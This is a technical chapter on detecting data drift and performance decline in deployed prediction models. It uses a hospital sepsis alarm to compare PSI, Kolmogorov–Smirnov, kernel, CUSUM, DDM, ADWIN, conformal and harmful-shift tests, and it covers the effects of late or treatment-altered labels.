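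### The population stability index

A bank waits about a year to find out whether its new borrowers default. In the meantime, it can check whether they resemble the borrowers its model was fitted to. The most widely used measure for this, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, is the population stability index, or PSI. It sorts cases into bands and adds up

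PSI = Σ (*Pⱼ* − *qⱼ*) × ln(*Pⱼ* / *qⱼ*),

where *qⱼ* is the share of cases in band *j* in a reference sample and *Pⱼ* is the share now. By custom, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. (These limits are rules of thumb, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2.)

Suppose the example hospital sorts its patients into three bands by their sepsis score.

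| Band | Reference | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The PSI of 0.063 counts as no substantial change, yet the high-risk band has grown by half, or 1,000 patients a year. At the 24 hospitals that Wong, Cao and colleagues studied, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21%. The PSI for alerts against no alerts was only a little over 0.1, which counts as a small change.

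The usual limits also stay the same regardless of the number of cases and bands. With 100 new patients in ten equal bands, chance alone takes the PSI above 0.1 in more than a third of checks. With 10,000 new patients in three bands, chance takes it above 0.0006 in only about one check in twenty, so a PSI of 0.063 is overwhelming evidence of a change. If a band is empty in one sample but not the other, the PSI is infinite.

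As an alternative, du Pisanie and colleagues propose dividing each band's change by √(*qⱼ*(1 − *qⱼ*)) and averaging the results, weighting each band by its share in the reference. They suggest treating a value above 0.1 as important in practice. The hospital's bands give 0.15, so this measure would have caught the change.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bands. For every possible value *x* of a score or indicator, it takes the share of old cases at or below *x* and the share of new cases at or below *x*. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

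*D* = max |*F*ₒₗ𝒹(*x*) − *F*ₙₑ𝓌(*x*)|.

With *n* cases in each sample, the test signals at the 5% level when *D* is above about 1.36 × √(2/*n*). At this level, it signals in 5% of checks when nothing has changed.

| Cases in each sample | Gap needed for a signal |
|---|---|
| 100 | 19 percentage points |
| 833 (one month at the example hospital) | 6.7 points |
| 10,000 | 1.9 points |
| 100,000 | 0.61 points |

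In the example with three bands, the largest gap is 10 points, so two months of stays would be enough to detect it. But with 100,000 cases in each sample, the test flags a gap of just over 0.6 points, which would rarely matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example of a bank whose share of male clients rises from 50% to 50.5%. If the bank treats the old share as exact and has 100,000 new clients, the test rejects stability with a *p*-value of 0.15%. Some lenders rescore millions of customers a month, and at that size almost any difference is statistically significant.

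The test can also miss changes that matter, because a small group of patients has little effect on the overall shares. If the rare form of sepsis in the earlier example went from one stay in a thousand to two, the largest gap would be about 0.1 percentage points, too small to detect even with 100,000 stays in each sample.

### Kernel and classifier tests

The PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test usually examine one indicator at a time, so they can miss a change in how indicators combine. Suppose half the patients used to have both a fast pulse and a fever, and the other half had neither. Now half have only a fast pulse and half have only a fever. Each sign is still present in 50% of patients, so neither test detects a change.

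A kernel test compares whole patients. It needs a kernel, a function *k* that measures how similar two cases are, and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining*, write it as

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where *x* and *x*′ are random old cases and *y* and *y*′ are random new ones. If nothing has changed, old and new cases are as similar to each other as they are among themselves, and the result is zero. In the example, let the similarity be 1 for identical patients and halve it for each sign that differs. Two old patients then have an average similarity of 0.625, as do two new ones, but an old and a new patient have only 0.5. The MMD² is 0.25.

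To check whether the difference between two samples could be due to chance, the software pools them, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates the difference for each split. It signals drift if the original difference is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones. The computing time grows with the square of the number of cases, and the result depends on the choice of kernel, the function that measures how similar two cases are.

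A classifier test trains a second model to tell old cases from new ones. If it does better than guessing on cases it hasn't seen, the data have changed. With 500 old and 500 new test cases, getting more than about 526 right would be a signal at the 5% level. The second model's weights also give some idea of what changed. But the model will use anything that separates the samples, including the admission date or a patient number that rises over time. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, warns that operators have to remove such indicators, because they make any two periods look different.

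### Adding up small errors with CUSUM

Operators need outcomes to tell whether the system's predictions have become less accurate, because tests of inputs can't show this. The oldest of the common methods for detecting such a decline is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page published in 1954.

Suppose the hospital subtracts the number of sepsis cases the model predicted for each month from the number the coders recorded. With about 25 cases a month, chance gives this error *e* a standard deviation of about 5. CUSUM keeps a running sum:

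*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *eₜ* − *k*), with a signal when *Sₜ* > *h*.

The allowance *k* stops ordinary variation from building up and is usually half the shift the operators want to catch. The hospital wants to catch a rise of 5 cases a month, so it sets *k* to 2.5 and *h* to 20.

| Month | Error | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | +6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | +8 | 9 |
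| 6 | +4 | 10.5 |
| 7 | +9 | 17 |
| 8 | +7 | 21.5 (signal) |

No month was off by more than two standard deviations, so checking each month separately would have found nothing. CUSUM signaled in the eighth month because the model had underestimated sepsis five months in a row.

A lower threshold would have caught this sooner but would cause more false alarms. The averages in the next table are calculated assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

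| Threshold *h* | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a rise of 5 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 4.4 months |
| 15 | 10 years | 6.4 months |
| 20 | 28 years | 8.4 months |
| 25 | 78 years | 10.4 months |

Each step down the table adds two months of delay but makes false alarms about a third as frequent. For a single sepsis alarm, a threshold of 10 seems best, since one wasted investigation every three years is a small burden. The coding delay adds about another month to every figure in the last column.

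The hospital had to know the normal variation in advance and choose a shift to look for. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticises CUSUM for relying on such assumptions about the data before and after a change, because operators rarely know what kind of change to expect. The hospital's CUSUM also detects only underestimates, so the hospital would need a second sum for overestimates. The related Page–Hinkley test replaces the known baseline with the average error so far.

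### DDM and ADWIN

Two later detectors were designed for models that make predictions in a continuous stream. The drift detection method, or DDM, which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, tracks the share of wrong predictions since the last reset. After *t* predictions with an error rate of *pₜ*, the standard error is *sₜ* = √(*pₜ*(1 − *pₜ*)/*t*). DDM stores the values of *p* and *s* from the moment when their sum was lowest, and signals when

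*pₜ* + *sₜ* ≥ *p*ₘᵢₙ + 3*s*ₘᵢₙ.

If a model's error rate jumps from 10% to 20% after 1,000 predictions, DDM signals drift about 240 predictions later. If the jump comes after 10,000 predictions, the delay is about 640, because DDM averages the new errors with a longer record of good performance. It can take much longer to detect a slow decline. A variant, EDDM, measures the distance between successive errors to catch gradual change earlier, but Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, note that it is sensitive to noise and so more prone to false alarms.

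The error rate is also a poor measure when the event is rare. If a fault stopped the example hospital's alarm from ever sounding, its error rate would fall from 7% to 3%, and DDM would register an improvement. The hospital should track missed cases and false alerts separately.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, deals with the long record by cutting it. It keeps a window of recent errors and tries different ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a limit *ε*, it signals and drops the older part. As *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes it, the window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. In its simplest form the limit is

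*ε* = √(½ × (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁) × ln(4*n*/*δ*)),

where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of cases in the two parts, *n* is their total, and *δ* is the operator's tolerance for false alarms.

The limit is high because ADWIN tries many splits. For a year of stays at the example hospital, divided into halves of 5,000, with *δ* at 0.002, the limit is 5.8 percentage points. The alarm's error rate would have to rise from 7% to almost 13% from one half to the next for ADWIN to signal at that split. Versions that also use the variance of the errors are more sensitive.

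### Fifty indicators a week

Hospitals and banks often run a separate test on every indicator. If the example hospital tests 50 indicators each week at the 5% level and nothing changes, it will average 2.5 false alarms a week, or 130 a year. If the indicators are independent, 92% of weeks will have at least one false alarm. When indicators move together, as pulse and temperature do, the false alarms fall in fewer weeks, but the yearly average is still 130.

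The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. At 0.1% per test, at most 5% of weeks have a false alarm, which is still up to two or three weeks a year. To keep the risk at 5% for the whole year, the hospital would have to divide by 2,600, the number of tests in a year. An indicator would then have to shift 2.2 times as far as without a correction to trigger an alarm, or the hospital would need nearly five times as many patients to detect the same shift.

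CUSUM has the same problem. Fifty independent sums with a threshold of 10 would give a false alarm about every three and a half weeks, while a threshold of 25 would give one about every year and a half. So the threshold that suits a single sepsis alarm is far too low for a dashboard.

### Betting that nothing has changed

Dividing the significance level by the number of tests requires knowing that number in advance, which is impossible for a system that runs indefinitely. A conformal test martingale gives a guarantee on false alarms without needing the number. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) explains it as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

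1. The software gives each new case a score for how strange it is, for example how far the outcome exceeded the prediction.
2. It calculates a *p*-value, which is the share of all cases so far that are at least as strange, with ties settled at random.
3. It starts with a capital of 1 and bets on the next *p*-value. A bet on low values multiplies the capital by 1.5 − *p*, and a bet on high values by 0.5 + *p*.
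4. It signals when the capital reaches 100.

If nothing has changed, a new case is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so *p* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Both bets then leave the capital unchanged on average. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the chance that such a fair game ever multiplies the starting capital by *c* is at most 1/*c*. With a limit of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

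If new cases start to fall only in the stranger half of the ranking, a bet on low values grows by about 24% per case and reaches 100 after about 21 cases. In practice, the software divides its capital between both bets and a reserve, and shifts a little between them after each case. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. The median delay in detecting the change ranged from 55 to 156 wines, depending on the model. A version that ignored the quality ratings and scored each wine by its distance from the nearest one in the training data had a median delay of 29.

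The test's capital shrinks while the data are stable. In a simulation, the median after a million stable cases was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, and a test that has lost that much would take a very long time to recover after a real change. Vovk and colleagues therefore also measure how much the capital has grown since its lowest earlier point, which is a form of CUSUM. This detects changes faster but gives up the guarantee of at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, so operators can limit only how often false alarms occur.

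The guarantee also assumes that, without drift, the order of cases doesn't matter. Hospital data break that assumption every winter, so the test can signal a change that is real but harmless. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses sepsis as an example. If patients become somewhat younger, the training data still include many similar cases and their risk is easy to predict, so nobody needs an alarm. If patients become much older than those in the training data, or a new microbe makes children severely ill, the hospital needs an alarm quickly. WATCH gives more weight to the old cases that resemble the new patients, so a mild change in the mix doesn't make the new patients look unusual. The method is only as good as these weights, which the software has to estimate. Early versions of the paper also left out an assumption that the theory needs, an error the researchers later corrected.

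### Harmless drift and hidden harm

A test for changes in the inputs can be a poor guide to whether the predictions have become worse, and vice versa. Inputs often change without making the predictions worse. The model may hardly use the indicator that changed, or the new cases may be easier to predict than the old ones.

*McUDI* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the inputs of models that predict failures of hard disks and computing jobs. It counted a period as harmful if the model's error rate had changed significantly since the period before. The test flagged 72% of the harmful periods for disks and 90% for jobs, but it also flagged 91% of the harmless periods for disks and all of them for jobs. Operators could therefore learn almost nothing from a flag about whether the error rate had changed.

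Testing only the indicators that mattered most to the model reduced the share of harmless periods wrongly flagged to 56% for disks, but the share was still 99% for jobs. Retraining only after one of these drift signals, rather than every period, reduced the number of labels needed by 6% for disks and 9% for jobs, a small gain for the added complexity.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) detected drift in images best by running them through an already trained classifier and testing its outputs instead of the raw pixels. Kore and colleagues (2024) tried drift detectors on chest X-rays from before and during the arrival of COVID-19. They found that a model's performance did not reliably show whether the X-rays had changed, and that detection depended heavily on the number of images.

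Predictions can also get worse while the inputs stay the same. If a new microbe doubled the risk of sepsis for any given set of readings, every indicator and score would keep its old distribution, and the PSI would stay at zero. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) created both kinds of change in seven real datasets. In some runs they shuffled the indicators, so that one column's values appeared in another. In others they changed only the labels, from one class to another. The table gives the average rank of some of the 14 detectors for sudden changes, where 1 is best.

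| Detector | What it tracks | Shuffled indicators | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 1.0 | 13.1 |
| SEED | Errors | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| STEPD | Errors | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| DDM | Errors | 11.4 | 9.9 |
| CUSUM | Errors | 11.9 | 9.2 |

ABCD(X) ranked first on every dataset when the researchers shuffled the indicators, but almost last when they changed only the labels, because it doesn't use labels. It didn't detect every change in the inputs either. Its average rank was 12.7 when the researchers dropped all cases in which one indicator was above its usual median. SEED and STEPD, which compare recent errors with earlier ones, did well in both tests.

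The type of drift also affects how much retraining helps. In Oda's simulations, retraining after a change in inputs alone used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Retraining after a change in the rule linking inputs to labels raised it from 60.4% to 86.2%.

A detector can test for both changes at once. Oda trains one classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their indicators, and another that also uses their labels. If the second does clearly better, the labels add information about when a case occurred, so the relation between indicators and labels has changed. If old and new cases barely overlap, the method reports an inconclusive result. For example, records of adults can't be used to test whether the risk in newborns has changed.

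### Which detector is best?

Oda compared this method with others on artificial streams of 20,000 cases, some stable and some with a change halfway through. The "small rule change" in the table moves a cut-off that decides the label.

| Method | Runs with a false alarm | Changes missed | Delay in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of small rule changes | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
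| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| Classifier test on inputs | 0% | All rule changes | 1,000 |
| WATCH (Oda's version) | 20% | 60% of small rule changes | 34–5,506 |
| Oda's two classifiers | 0% | None | 500–1,650 |

At the example hospital, a detection delay of 1,000 cases would last about five weeks, and one of 5,320 cases would last more than six months. Late labels add to that delay. When Oda held labels back by 1,000 cases, his method detected rule changes exactly 1,000 cases later.

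The two classifiers' perfect record deserves some caution. Oda designed both the method and the test, and the changes in the test were cleaner than most real ones. Even with no false alarms in 40 runs, the true rate could be as high as 9%.

The results of two larger comparisons differ from Oda's, and partly from each other. Page–Hinkley did well in Oda's test but was among the worst of the 14 detectors that Cerqueira and colleagues compared, even after they tuned its settings. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran ten detectors with default settings on 16 datasets. They found Page–Hinkley slow but good at avoiding false alarms, which kept its overall score competitive, and SEED fast but rather prone to false alarms. Neither study found a detector that was best at everything, and both found gradual changes harder to detect than sudden ones.

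The disagreement comes partly from the models that the detectors monitor. Iovine and colleagues tested DDM with three prediction models on one artificial stream. It averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms with a simple probability model, but 1,408 with a decision tree. By a common measure that combines false alarms, delay and missed changes, DDM was the best of three detectors with the probability model and the worst with the decision tree. Even at its best, it missed 70% of the changes. A hospital that replaces its logistic regression with decision trees, as Epic did, therefore can't assume that its old detector settings still work.

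Real warning systems are harder to monitor than these benchmarks suggest. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled their data to remove any existing drift, which also removed seasonal patterns, and they assumed that every label arrives immediately. Before relying on a detector, a hospital could replay a few years of its own records, insert changes of known size and measure the false alarms and detection delays.

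### When every update moves the reference

A drift detector usually compares new cases with the data used to train the current model, and each retraining replaces that data. Slow drift can therefore continue for years without ever producing a large difference between the two.

Suppose the example hospital's score bands start with 50%, 30% and 20% of patients, and each month one percentage point of patients moves from the low-risk band to the high-risk band. The table shows the PSI of the newest month against three references, ignoring chance variation. The fixed reference is a sample from before the drift began.

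| Months of drift | Bands now | PSI against last month | PSI against the current training data | PSI against the fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 37/30/33% | 0.0006 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 18 | 32/30/38% | 0.0006 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 26/30/44% | 0.0006 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

After two years, the high-risk band has more than doubled. The PSI stays at 0.03, far below the customary limit, because it compares current data with training data that are always only about seven and a half months behind. With 833 stays a month, a monthly change of one percentage point is about half the standard error of the difference, so a significance test at the 5% level that compares each month with the previous one would signal only about 8% of the time. If each month were compared with the same fixed month of 833 stays instead, the test would almost certainly signal within a year.

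Detectors that track errors have the same weakness. If the hospital resets DDM with every new version, the detector never has more than a month of predictions. If each version is slightly worse than the last, every reset makes the latest error rate the new baseline. Conformal tests can stop detecting a change even without a reset, because new cases are added to the set against which later cases are ranked. In some of Vovk and colleagues' tests, the capital stopped growing partway through the red wines, once that set included enough of them for red wine to seem normal.

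Updates can also cause false alarms. If a new version gives everyone slightly higher scores, more patients enter the high-risk band even though the patients are the same. To avoid this, the hospital can leave the original version running in the background and use its scores for all comparisons. The hospital never acts on these scores, so the only drawback is the extra computing time.

To detect slow drift, the hospital could keep a fixed reference: the indicators, original scores and error rates from the year it first validated the alarm. It could then compare each new month with both that year and the latest training data. A sudden change, such as a new laboratory machine, shows up in both comparisons, but a slow one shows up only against the fixed year. The reference should cover all twelve months, so that the hospital can compare January with January, and should include labels as well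 as inputs.

A fixed reference goes out of date when a permanent, harmless change occurs, such as the opening of a ward for older patients. The test would then signal drift every month. The hospital can add a second fixed reference after the change, but it should keep the first and record why it added another. Otherwise, repeated replacements gradually turn the fixed reference into a moving one that is updated less often than usual.

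Restarting a test also increases the risk of a false alarm. A conformal test with a 1% lifetime risk has that risk again after each restart, so monthly restarts could raise the total to nearly 12% a year. Oda suggests giving each successive test a smaller share of the total risk, proportional to 1/*r*² for the *r*th test. To keep the total at 1%, the first test would signal when its capital reached 164, the second at 658 and the twelfth at about 23,700. Later tests would need much stronger evidence, so a hospital that restarts its tests every month would gradually lose the ability to detect small changes.

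## Monitoring when outcomes are late, missing or altered

CUSUM, DDM and the other detectors that track errors need outcomes that arrive soon, cover every case and don't depend on the alert. A live warning system rarely has such outcomes.

Late labels delay monitoring and can distort it. Patients with sepsis stay in hospital longer, so their records usually reach the coders last. Suppose the example hospital evaluates its alerts when the coders have finished 90% of the stays without sepsis but only 60% of the stays with it. It will count 108 correct alerts and 524 false ones, so 17% of its alerts will seem correct instead of 24%. To avoid this, the hospital has to wait until every stay from the period has a code.

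Missing labels usually make an alarm look better than it is. If no alert sounds and nobody recognises the patient's sepsis, the record shows a correct prediction. A tax office has the same problem with false claims it never checks.

Successful treatment makes an alarm look worse. Suppose staff act on the hospital's 180 correct alerts and prevent sepsis in half of those patients. The table compares that year with one in which the alarm really has deteriorated, catching half as many cases.

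| | Nobody acts in time | Staff prevent 90 cases | The alarm gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 762 | 762 | 762 |
| Alerts followed by sepsis | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Share of alerts that seem correct | 24% | 12% | 12% |
| Cases without an alert | 120 | 120 | 210 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 30% |
| All recorded cases | 300 | 210 | 300 |

The share of correct alerts falls to 12% in both of the last two columns, but the total number of cases falls only when staff prevent some. The hospital should therefore watch the total as well, although a milder winter or a change in coding could also lower it.

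A model's accuracy can also rise when using it harms patients. In some of the simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUROC went up by more than 0.1 after a hospital began using such a model.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If labels take too long to arrive, operators can try to estimate accuracy from the scores alone. The simplest method is to add up the scores of a group of patients. If the scores are well calibrated, the sum is the number of cases to expect in that group. Suppose the alarm sounds for 70 patients this month and their average score is 0.20. The hospital can expect about 14 of them to have sepsis, so about 20% of the alerts should be correct. This estimate is available the same day, but it is only as accurate as the calibration, which may have worsened since the last check.

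Average thresholded confidence, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2022, doesn't need calibrated scores. It works in four steps.

1. The operators take labelled cases that the model wasn't trained on and measure its error rate. For the example alarm this is 7%.
2. They give each case a confidence value, such as the distance between its score and the alert threshold.
3. They find the cut-off that has 7% of the labelled cases below it.
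4. They count how many new cases fall below the same cut-off. If 10% do, the estimated error rate is 10%.

The method assumes only that the number of cases below the cut-off stays equal to the number of errors when the data change. They don't have to be the same cases. Like DDM, the method tracks only the overall error rate, which is a poor measure when the event is rare.

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) relies on a different assumption, that the outcome may become more or less common but patients with and without it still look the same as before. The example hospital could then work out the sepsis rate from the number of alerts. The alarm sounds for 60% of patients with sepsis and 6% of the others, so if *π* is the sepsis rate, the share of patients with an alert is

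0.60*π* + 0.06(1 − *π*).

When the usual 7.6% of patients set off an alert, the sepsis rate *π* is 3%. If the share of patients setting off alerts rises to 9.2%, *π* must have doubled to 6%. But if the share rose to 21%, as it did at the 24 hospitals in the first weeks of COVID-19, the formula would put *π* at 28%, even if most of the new alerts came from COVID-19 patients whose readings only resembled sepsis.

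*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that operators can detect more than changes in the inputs if they make an assumption like this. But without labels, no method can detect every change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Like the new microbe in the earlier example, a vaccine that halved the risk of sepsis for any given readings would leave the readings and scores unchanged. The estimated share of correct alerts would stay at 24% while the true share fell to 12%.

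A few labels can reveal such a change. Suppose the software estimates an error rate of 7% for a month's 833 stays, and doctors then review a random 100 of those stays. If the software's estimate for the 100 is also 7% but the doctors find errors in 10%, the hospital adds the three-point difference to the estimate for the whole month. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies it to monitoring. The correction is noisy with only 100 reviews, but it works even if the relation between readings and outcomes changes.

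### Testing for harm instead of change

Many changes in the data are harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) therefore presents a test that signals only when a model's errors have increased by more than its operators will accept.

The test uses labelled cases from before launch to calculate an upper bound on the model's original error rate. After launch, it calculates a lower bound on the average error so far and updates it with each new label. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the operators' tolerance.

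An ordinary confidence bound wouldn't work here. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried one with a 10% chance of being wrong in a single check. When they recalculated it as data came in, the chance that it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%. They therefore used bounds that hold at every moment simultaneously. If the operators choose a limit of 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs and however the data drift. The guarantee requires that each error has a maximum size and that cases are independent, so it doesn't cover patients who infect each other. The test can use labels that arrive late, but they delay the alarm.

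Suppose the example hospital tracks the share of alerts that are false, which was 76% in the first year, and tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points. The first year's figure could be about 3 points too low by chance, so the lower bound has to exceed 84%. If the true share jumps to 88% when monitoring begins, the test needs roughly 650 labelled alerts, or ten months of data. If the hospital tolerated no rise, the test would need about 125 alerts, or two months of data. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves a similar relation for a related test, whose expected delay shrinks as the increase in error grows.

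The delay is longer if the jump comes after years of good performance, because the test averages all errors since monitoring began. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test with every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests signals, but this limits only how often false alarms occur.

The hospital would also see a jump to 88% if staff prevented half the true cases. The test would then signal harm because the alarm was working. Its guarantee covers errors due to chance, but not those caused by biased labels.

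Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it altered pictures, treating a 10-point rise in errors as harmful. Moving the digits within the picture consistently set off the alarm, although this looks to a person like the mildest change. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. Both experiments supplied the true labels immediately.

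### Replacing the missing labels with a second model

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues adapted the test for systems that get no labels after launch. They trained a second model to estimate the likely size of the first model's error from a case's indicators. This can be easier than the original task if the first model's errors are concentrated in a few recognisable groups.

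The estimates are still poor, so the method uses them only to separate large errors from small ones. On labelled data, it looks for a cut-off in the estimated error above which at most about 20% of cases actually have small errors. After launch, it tracks the share of cases above the cut-off and signals when that share has risen by more than chance can explain.

The guarantee on false alarms also requires that cases the second model wrongly puts above the cut-off don't become more common after launch. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings.

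To test the method, they removed some groups of cases from the training data of four datasets and gradually brought them back after launch, which produced more than 7,000 shifts. They counted a shift as harmful if the same test, given the true errors, raised an alarm. The label-free version caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. When they put the estimated errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, it caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

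The method did less well on real differences between places and years. Amoukou and colleagues trained models on 2014 census data from one US state to predict whether people earned over $50,000, then applied them to other states and later years. The method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, compared with 1% for the direct version, and 2% of the method's alarms were false.

The guarantee limits only false alarms, so missing half the harmful shifts does not violate it. The method would not detect the vaccine in the earlier example, because the second model receives the same readings as before and estimates the same errors. The method is a useful early check for a bank that waits a year for its labels, but the bank still has to check the labels when they arrive.

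### WATCH and the cause of a change

WATCH, the method from Prinster and colleagues that adapts to mild changes in the mix of patients, needs labels. It runs two conformal tests in parallel. One checks only the inputs, and the other measures how unusual the outcomes are after giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. If only the second test raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the new cases are probably too different from the old ones for the weighting to help, though the relation could also have changed.

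In a test on US medical spending data, the researchers changed the mix of people after 500 cases, which made prediction slightly easier. An ordinary conformal test raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH adapted and did not. In a test on photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when the brightness changed slightly, but it did when 70% of the pictures were severely altered.

The researchers also changed the relation itself in three datasets and compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. The table gives the average number of cases before each test signalled, with the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%.

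| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconducting materials | 173 | 803 |

Much of this advantage disappeared when the researchers instead required only that false alarms average at least 20,000 cases apart. The delays were then 102 and 111 cases for medical spending, and 156 and 154 for bicycle hire.

The two tests also detect different changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test tracked how often the true value fell outside the predicted range, so it would not signal an improvement. WATCH checks whether outcomes are becoming less strange as well as stranger, so it can also signal when predictions have become better than expected. WATCH would suit a hospital that wants to know about any unexplained change, but Podkopaev and Ramdas's slower test may be more practical for one that will investigate only if patients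 are at risk.

### Monitoring patients whom nobody treated

None of these tests corrects for treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by restricting monitoring to patients who received only ordinary care, whose outcomes still show the risk the score was meant to predict.

Untreated patients mostly have low scores. As staff come to trust an alarm, they treat more of the high-risk patients, so the sepsis rate and the AUROC among untreated patients change even if the alarm works as well as before. Feng and colleagues therefore compare untreated patients only with earlier untreated patients who had the same score. This comparison is valid under either of two assumptions.

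The first is that, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to how ill they would have become without treatment. The comparison can also adjust for other recorded information that doctors used. If 15% of untreated patients with a score of 0.20 develop sepsis, then 15% is the risk for everyone with that score, and the score is too high.

Doctors often see things that the record doesn't show, so the second assumption allows them to pick out the sicker patients for treatment, as long as the resulting difference in risk stays the same over time. Suppose the untreated patients' risk is always 5 percentage points below the average for their score. The 15% rate among them is then weak evidence of whether the score of 0.20 was right. But if that rate rises to 25%, the risk for everyone with that score has risen by 10 points, because the constant difference cancels out.

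Feng and colleagues combined this comparison with a form of CUSUM and tested it in simulations. The doctors' trust in the model made little difference when risks changed at both ends of the scale. But when risks changed most for high-risk patients and doctors treated nearly everyone with a score above 50%, detection took much longer, because few of the affected patients remained untreated. In the worst case for the second assumption, doctors began to rely on unrecorded signs just as the model failed, and the chance of detecting the failure fell by 30%.

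After a large change, retraining also increased the median delay before an alarm by 80 patients. After a smaller change, fewer than half the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had already repaired the model. An alarm is unnecessary in that case, but an operator can trust the absence of one only if monitoring and retraining use different patients, because reusing the same outcomes for both would bias the test.

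The researchers replayed 2,434 records from a San Francisco hospital to see when the method would have caught a failing model. The model predicted nausea and vomiting after surgery and was trained on patients up to May 2019. Monitoring began in December 2019. The CUSUM started to climb in May 2020 and the alarm came late that year, so detection took about half a year. The researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm. A version that retrained after every ten patients raised no alarm, but its monitoring began only in October 2020, after the climb had started. The method also assumes that outcomes arrive at once, which is nearly true of nausea after an operation, but the example hospital would have to add its coding delay to the detection time.

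### Choosing what to monitor

A second study, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), simulates a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a high score by booking a follow-up appointment. The study compares a naive monitor, which uses the recorded outcomes without adjustment, with six that correct for the doctors' response.

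The six approaches combined three things to monitor with two sources of data. Each tracked the overall share of correct predictions, that share within chosen groups of patients, or whether the predicted risks were too extreme in any group. The data came either from patients whose doctors chose their follow-up freely or from patients whose follow-up was partly decided by chance. To correct the overall share, the software weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of the follow-up decision that patient received.

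The naive monitor was the fastest when the model failed for all patients, partly because successful follow-ups had made the model look worse before it failed. In other simulations it was among the slowest. Of the six corrected monitors, those that checked for extreme predictions were consistently the most likely to detect a failure. They don't need the inverse weights, but they can also raise an alarm because of a small group of patients for whom the model was never accurate.

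Randomising the follow-ups sped up detection when the failure affected predictions for patients with an appointment, because more patients then got one, but slowed it when the failure affected predictions for patients without one. Most of the corrected monitors work only if some patients of every kind receive the treatment and some go without it. Doctors follow a more accurate model more consistently, which leaves fewer similar patients who were treated differently. A hold-out group would preserve some of these comparisons, but it raises the ethical problem already described.

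### Reviewing records at random

All these methods compare predictions with the label, so they can't detect a label that differs from the target. The most direct way to find this fault is for experts to review a random sample of records, including some from patients who set off no alert.

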